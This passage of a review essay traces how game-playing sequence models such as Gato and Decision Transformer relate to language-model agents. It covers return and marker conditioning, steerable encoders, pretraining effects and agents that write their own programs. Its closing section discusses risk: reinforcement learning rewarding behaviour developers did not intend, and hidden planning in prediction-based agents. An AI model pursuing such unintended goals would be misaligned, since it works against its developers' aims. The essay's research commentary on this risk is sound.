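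The console comparison is roughly fair to Gato, whose skills carried over mainly to related tasks, but it has not held up as a view of what one network can do. Szot and colleagues found that a 0.5-billion-parameter agent trained on data from all their domains did better than agents trained on one domain each. It led in all five domains they tested, by 12.5 points on robot-arm tasks and by 0.8 to 2.6 points on the others. Marcus also wrote in 2022 that no AI was remotely close to reasoning about an arbitrary problem and giving a coherent answer. General-purpose models now do this routinely. Shanahan's narrower doubt has held up better, because the later agents needed more than scaling.

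A third group stressed where the skills came from. In a LessWrong thread on the paper by Reed and colleagues, one commenter argued that Gato only mimics and can't try out different actions in simulation and learn from the results. The commenter thought that if researchers scaled it up, most of the added intelligence would come from the new demonstrations, and expected methods that experiment and plan to eventually improve faster. Another replied that a network trained on so much next-step prediction might already have learned to simulate, and that fixed weights don't prevent learning within an episode.

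The first commenter's forecast has been the most accurate of the three. Reinforcement learning made GEA and the Minecraft agents much better than cloning alone had, and it is now a standard part of training language-model agents. The chess and Sokoban networks give the reply some support, but nobody has shown that Gato simulates anything. The point about demonstrations applies less to language models than to Gato, because human text contains explanations, plans and corrected mistakes as well as finished performances. A network can therefore learn much more by copying it.

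### What carries over to text

A language model learns from many authors with different skills and aims, much as a game network trained on mixed records learns from many players. It has to infer from the context whose work it is continuing. Chen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer similarly uses its history to recognise which player it is imitating.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe the consequence for text with a simple formula. The text so far could belong to several kinds of document, such as an encyclopedia article or a forum post, and the model's prediction for the next token is a weighted average over these kinds:

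$$P(\text{token})=\sum_{k} w_k\,P_k(\text{token})$$

Here P_k is the probability that the token comes next in a document of kind k, and the weight w_k is the model's estimate of the probability that the document is of that kind. Whoever writes the context controls the weights, so a few sentences in the style of a forum can make the model write like a forum user. Similarly, one odd move led Bloom's corridor network to imitate the more random player in its data. Self-delusion occurs when the model's own output shifts the weights.

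Language-model agents also depend on the range of their training data. Szot and colleagues built their agent on a pretrained model of text and images. They trained it further by reinforcement learning, partly because successful demonstrations seldom show how to recover from a mistake. Agents trained offline on game records have the same problem of compounding errors.

### Asking a language model for good text

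Return conditioning has a close counterpart in text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compare their method to Decision Transformer. They split training documents into sentences, or into lines for code, and had an automatic scorer rate each one. They inserted a "good" marker before every segment that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learned to predict the whole sequence. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker.

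They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and tested three aims: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information, and following a style guide for Python code. The average toxicity score of the model's text was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with the markers. But the same classifier labelled the training data and scored the results, so the model may partly have learned what this classifier overlooks. Adding the markers only during later fine-tuning worked much less well.

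The failures that chance causes in games barely arise here. For a model that fits the data perfectly, the probability of a sentence x after the context h is

$$\pi(x\mid h,\text{good})=p(x\mid h)\,\frac{P(\text{good}\mid x,h)}{P(\text{good}\mid h)}$$

This is the formula that Brandfonbrener and colleagues analysed for games. But the toxicity score depends only on the sentence, so P(good | x, h) is either 1 or 0, and luck cannot affect whether a sentence is good. Suppose an ordinary model gives a polite reply 60% of the time, a blunt one 30% and an insult 10%. If only the insult counts as bad, the conditioned model is polite 67% of the time, blunt 33%, and never insulting.

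If a label depends on what happens after the text is written, it partly reflects chance. A model trained on sales messages labeled by whether they led to a purchase, then asked for a successful one, would also imitate poor messages that happened to reach eager buyers. Many tasks for language-model agents have this problem because the result depends on other people or a changing environment. Korbak and colleagues' success is therefore good evidence for conditioning on the quality of text but weak evidence for conditioning on real-world success.

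They also compared conditioning with training only on the better documents (filtering), the kind of comparison that had raised doubts about Decision Transformer. Filtering scored better on Python style, but conditioning gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability, which the researchers measured by how closely the model's predictions matched GPT-3's. Conditioning was also the only method among the best on all three tasks. This fits Chen and colleagues' reply about games, that a network can learn from poor examples without imitating them. A language model, for example, can still learn grammar and facts from an offensive sentence.

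Conditioning also did better than two offline reinforcement learning methods, one of which used learned values to weight the data, much as Metamon's networks did. The result differs from Pokémon's, probably because a sentence is scored immediately, so value learning has no distant outcome to trace back to earlier choices.

*A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* proposes replacing the two markers with a numerical score. A user could then request a score of 2 from a model whose best training example scored 1. In games, requesting higher scores than any in the records gave mixed results. Decision Transformer beat the best episode in its training data in Seaquest, but Multi-Game Decision Transformer improved when Tatematsu and Wachi stopped it from requesting returns that its data did not contain.

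### Keeping the instruction apart from the text

A "good" marker is one token among many, so later text can outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues moved the instruction out of the text. In their model, a separate encoder network reads a list of features the next passage should or should not have. The part that writes text can read the encoder's output but can't change it. The larger of their two models has 844 features, each covering a topic or a property of the text, whereas Korbak and colleagues used two markers.

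They also spliced together pieces of different documents during training, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next, so the model had to rely more on the features. If the user sets no features, the model predicts them for each new passage and conditions on its own predictions.

The larger model followed instructions given this way more strongly than similar open models followed prompts or activation edits, and it wrote as fluently. It also resisted adversarial prompts that defeated those models. It could be steered only about as well as one stronger competitor, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but it resisted adversarial prompts much better, despite being trained on less than 5% as many tokens. In a more controlled test, a model with 400 million parameters clearly beat a standard model of the same size trained with the same recipe.

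Decision Transformer also scored higher when Wang and colleagues gave the return a separate path to the output. In both cases, a request works better when it doesn't have to share a path with the history.

Researchers are still working on labels in pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), for example, inserts safety labels and short written reflections between passages of the training text. But as Castillo and colleagues point out, developers do most of the work of controlling language models in the last 1% or so of training, or after it.

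### Whether language pretraining helps with control

If acting and writing are both sequence prediction, a network that has learned one might learn the other faster. Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) tested this in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* on tasks that don't involve language. They used Decision Transformer's method to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model, and a much smaller network trained on Wikipedia.

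On nine running datasets, GPT-2 averaged 80.1 and the network pretrained on Wikipedia averaged 78.3, compared with the 74.7 Chen and colleagues reported without pretraining. The Wikipedia network came close to its best score in 36 to 48 minutes, while Decision Transformer took about three hours. Of the four Atari games, only Seaquest improved by more than the variation between runs, and there GPT-2 raised the score only from 2.5% to 3.0%. In Qbert, GPT-2 raised the score from 15.4% to 22.5%, still far below CQL's 104.2%. A network pretrained on images failed almost completely on the running tasks, averaging 3.7.

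Reid and colleagues foresaw a time when everyone would use a pretrained language model for offline reinforcement learning. Later tests made the benefit look narrower and easier to explain. Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, repeated the comparison on three of the datasets. GPT-2 scored 79.5 on Hopper, compared with 67.7 for the same network without pretraining, but the scores on the other two robots were nearly equal. On Hopper, the pretrained network also learned efficiently when it received no earlier steps as context. Takagi suggested that language training had given it something that could replace that context.

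*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) asked whether the language mattered at all. The researchers replaced Wikipedia with sequences of 100 meaningless symbols, in which each symbol depended only on the one before. They averaged results over 12 running datasets, with 20 training runs on each:

| Pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
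| Meaningless symbols | 73.6 |

Pretraining on meaningless symbols helped more than pretraining on Wikipedia, with a quarter as many updates. Making each symbol depend on two or five earlier ones didn't help further, and even sequences of independent symbols did at least as well as Wikipedia. Similar synthetic pretraining also improved CQL, which uses an ordinary network instead of a transformer. The benefit on these robots therefore can't come from knowledge in the text. Pretraining probably just gives the weights a better starting point.

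That result applies to robots whose input is a list of joint angles and speeds. The outcome differs when a task comes with pictures and written instructions. Szot and colleagues trained their small agent from four starting points, keeping the pretrained weights of the language part, the vision part, both or neither. The table gives success rates, except for Procgen, which is scored as a percentage of an expert's score, and phone control, which is scored by agreement with recorded human actions.

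| Pretrained parts | Picking up objects | Robot-arm tasks | Procgen games | Phone control | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 44.4 |
| Language only | 9.5 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 49.4 |
| Vision only | 34.5 | 13.0 | 24.5 | 28.3 | 70.6 |
| Both | 57.0 | 48.0 | 24.5 | 50.5 | 84.7 |

Pretrained vision mattered more than pretrained language. But once the agent had pretrained vision, pretrained language added 14 to 35 points in every domain except Procgen, where it added nothing. In Procgen the goal of each game stays the same, while in the other domains the agent has to interpret new instructions. Some of the gain may also come from the vision and language parts having already been trained to work together.

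A language model can also help by playing a task to produce training data for another agent. In *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM* (2025), a language model plays the first ten episodes of a task, and a separate agent learns from that record before it starts playing. In six environments, this reduced the amount of play needed by a factor of two to ten. The agent gets the knowledge from text through examples of sensible play instead of through initial weights, and this works even when the agent can't process text.

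### What language-model agents have that Gato lacked

The November 2026 experiments by Qiu and colleagues show what imitation, reinforcement learning and programming each add when language models play games. Their small real-time model initially took about 20 seconds per reply, and fewer than 1% of its replies were valid. It averaged 5.1% progress on 31 difficult tasks. Imitating a larger model's reasoning and actions raised this to 17.7%, mainly by teaching it to give short, valid replies. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 21.8% by improving the model's choice of actions, since the share of valid replies did not change.

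The two models then had the same average, but the small one was better than its teacher at platform and running games and worse at the six puzzles, where it reached 24.1% compared with the teacher's 45.5%. The researchers link this gap to puzzles that require a lot of search. The small model also writes out its reasoning before it acts, so learning to produce text that looks like deliberation does not bring all the benefits of deliberating well.

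In the second part of the study, the larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, did better by writing a program to play for it than by playing directly. The program read the screen and chose every action during up to eight one-minute attempts. Between attempts, the model examined the recorded screens and revised the code. Over 170 tasks, these programs averaged 47.8% progress, compared with 30.9% for the small model playing directly. On puzzles, the figures were 70.8% and 35.7%.

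The comparison gives the programs an advantage, because a larger model wrote them and only the best of the eight attempts counted. When Qwen3.8-27B both wrote the programs and played directly, the programs averaged 32.3% on the 31 difficult tasks and direct play averaged 26.5%. With so few tasks, that difference could be due to chance. With four full runs of each kind, the best run averaged 50.3% for programs and 36.9% for direct play, a statistically clear difference.

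A language model that writes a program to play a game can reason slowly while writing it, and the program can then act quickly. One such program, for the number puzzle 2048, read the board and chose a move in about 5 milliseconds. Some of the programs only react to the current screen, but the model can add a map or a search over moves if simple reactions keep failing. Decision Transformer and Gato had no comparable way to add a planner to themselves.

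Retraining worked much less well. Qiu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improve the small model at Stack, a game of dropping blocks onto a tower. GPT-6 Astra built a simulator of the game, prepared the training data, trained the model and revised its methods based on the results, while people made adjustments only between stages. In four games before retraining and four after, the average height rose from 1.75 to 3.25 layers out of 30. A hand-written program completed the tower in 14 of 16 simulated games. Although the small model barely improved, GPT-6 Astra carried out a long engineering project in which it had to set up and test each stage before moving to the next, and no action predictor described so far has done anything similar.

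A language model can also work inside an explicit planner. In *PriorZero* (2026), it suggests moves at the start of each search, and the search uses a world model that the system learns by playing.

### One agent for software and physical spaces

Computer-use agents are language models that also take images as input and operate ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard. In 2024 they had trouble clicking on the right spot. Now models write click coordinates as plain text, and the strongest agents do about as well using the screen as they do sending commands directly to the software.

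Aggarwal and Welleck tested whether these skills extend to physical spaces. They built programs that show a 3D scene or a video on a screen, with controls for moving around and selecting objects. They entered one agent, built on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, in four research competitions without tuning it for any of them. It came first in finding the part of a 3D scene that a person would use for an action, such as a drawer handle. It came second in marking objects in video, third in finding a place by asking a guide for directions, and sixth in following written directions through a building.

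This is much better evidence of general skill than Gato's scores on its training tasks. But the agent had help from specialised tools in each competition's software, such as networks that outline an object after a click. The software also finished each operation before the agent chose the next, so the competitions did not test fast control.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks with a pair of simulated robot arms. The model wrote its movements as text and succeeded in 56% of new attempts, compared with 59% for a specialised robot model trained on the same data. Gato's idea of treating every action as a token is therefore still in use. Aggarwal and Welleck cite Gato when they predict that one model will eventually write code and control robots. They expect reinforcement learning in simulated environments to matter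 more than collecting demonstrations, the only method Gato used.

Specialist agents still beat language models in some games, such as Pokémon battles, and reasoning models do much worse in fast 3D games that keep running while the model reasons. These results show that language models are not good players in every game. They are poor evidence that the models can't plan, because the same model may fail at a fast game and still write a program that wins it.

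### Agency and risk

There is a good case that the game agents tell us almost nothing about the common worry that an advanced AI might pursue a goal its developers did not intend, for a long time and in spite of obstacles. The agents failed to show that kind of persistence. Decision Transformer aims for a score that the user types in, and often matches it only loosely. Bloom's network kept walking after someone forced it to turn the wrong way. The Minecraft agent that found diamonds needed a list of 25 steps, and the networks in the Quake maze often missed a button they had to press.

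The game agents also did not go through reinforcement learning, the part of training most likely to produce unintended goals. They learned to do what the recorded players did. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets a high score, which may differ from what the developers wanted. Language-model agents are trained this way, and researchers can test them directly, so an analogy with Atari adds little to what such tests can show.

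The analogy is more useful for rebutting the claim that a language model is harmless because it only predicts text and has no planner. Metamon's policies also choose moves by prediction, without a planner, and they beat most human players. An inspector also can't tell from a program's design whether its network has learned to plan, as the Sokoban network did. The theorem by Richens and colleagues adds a general reason for caution, but it applies only to agents that can reach a wide range of goals.

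Imitation can also prepare an agent to become more capable through practice. OpenAI's Minecraft agent earned almost no reward from practice until it had learned by imitation. Szot and colleagues similarly found that practice alone could not bring an agent built on a pretrained model up to the level that imitation reached, but practice after imitation made it much better at picking up objects. A developer who tested only the imitator could easily have underestimated how capable it would become after another day or so of training.
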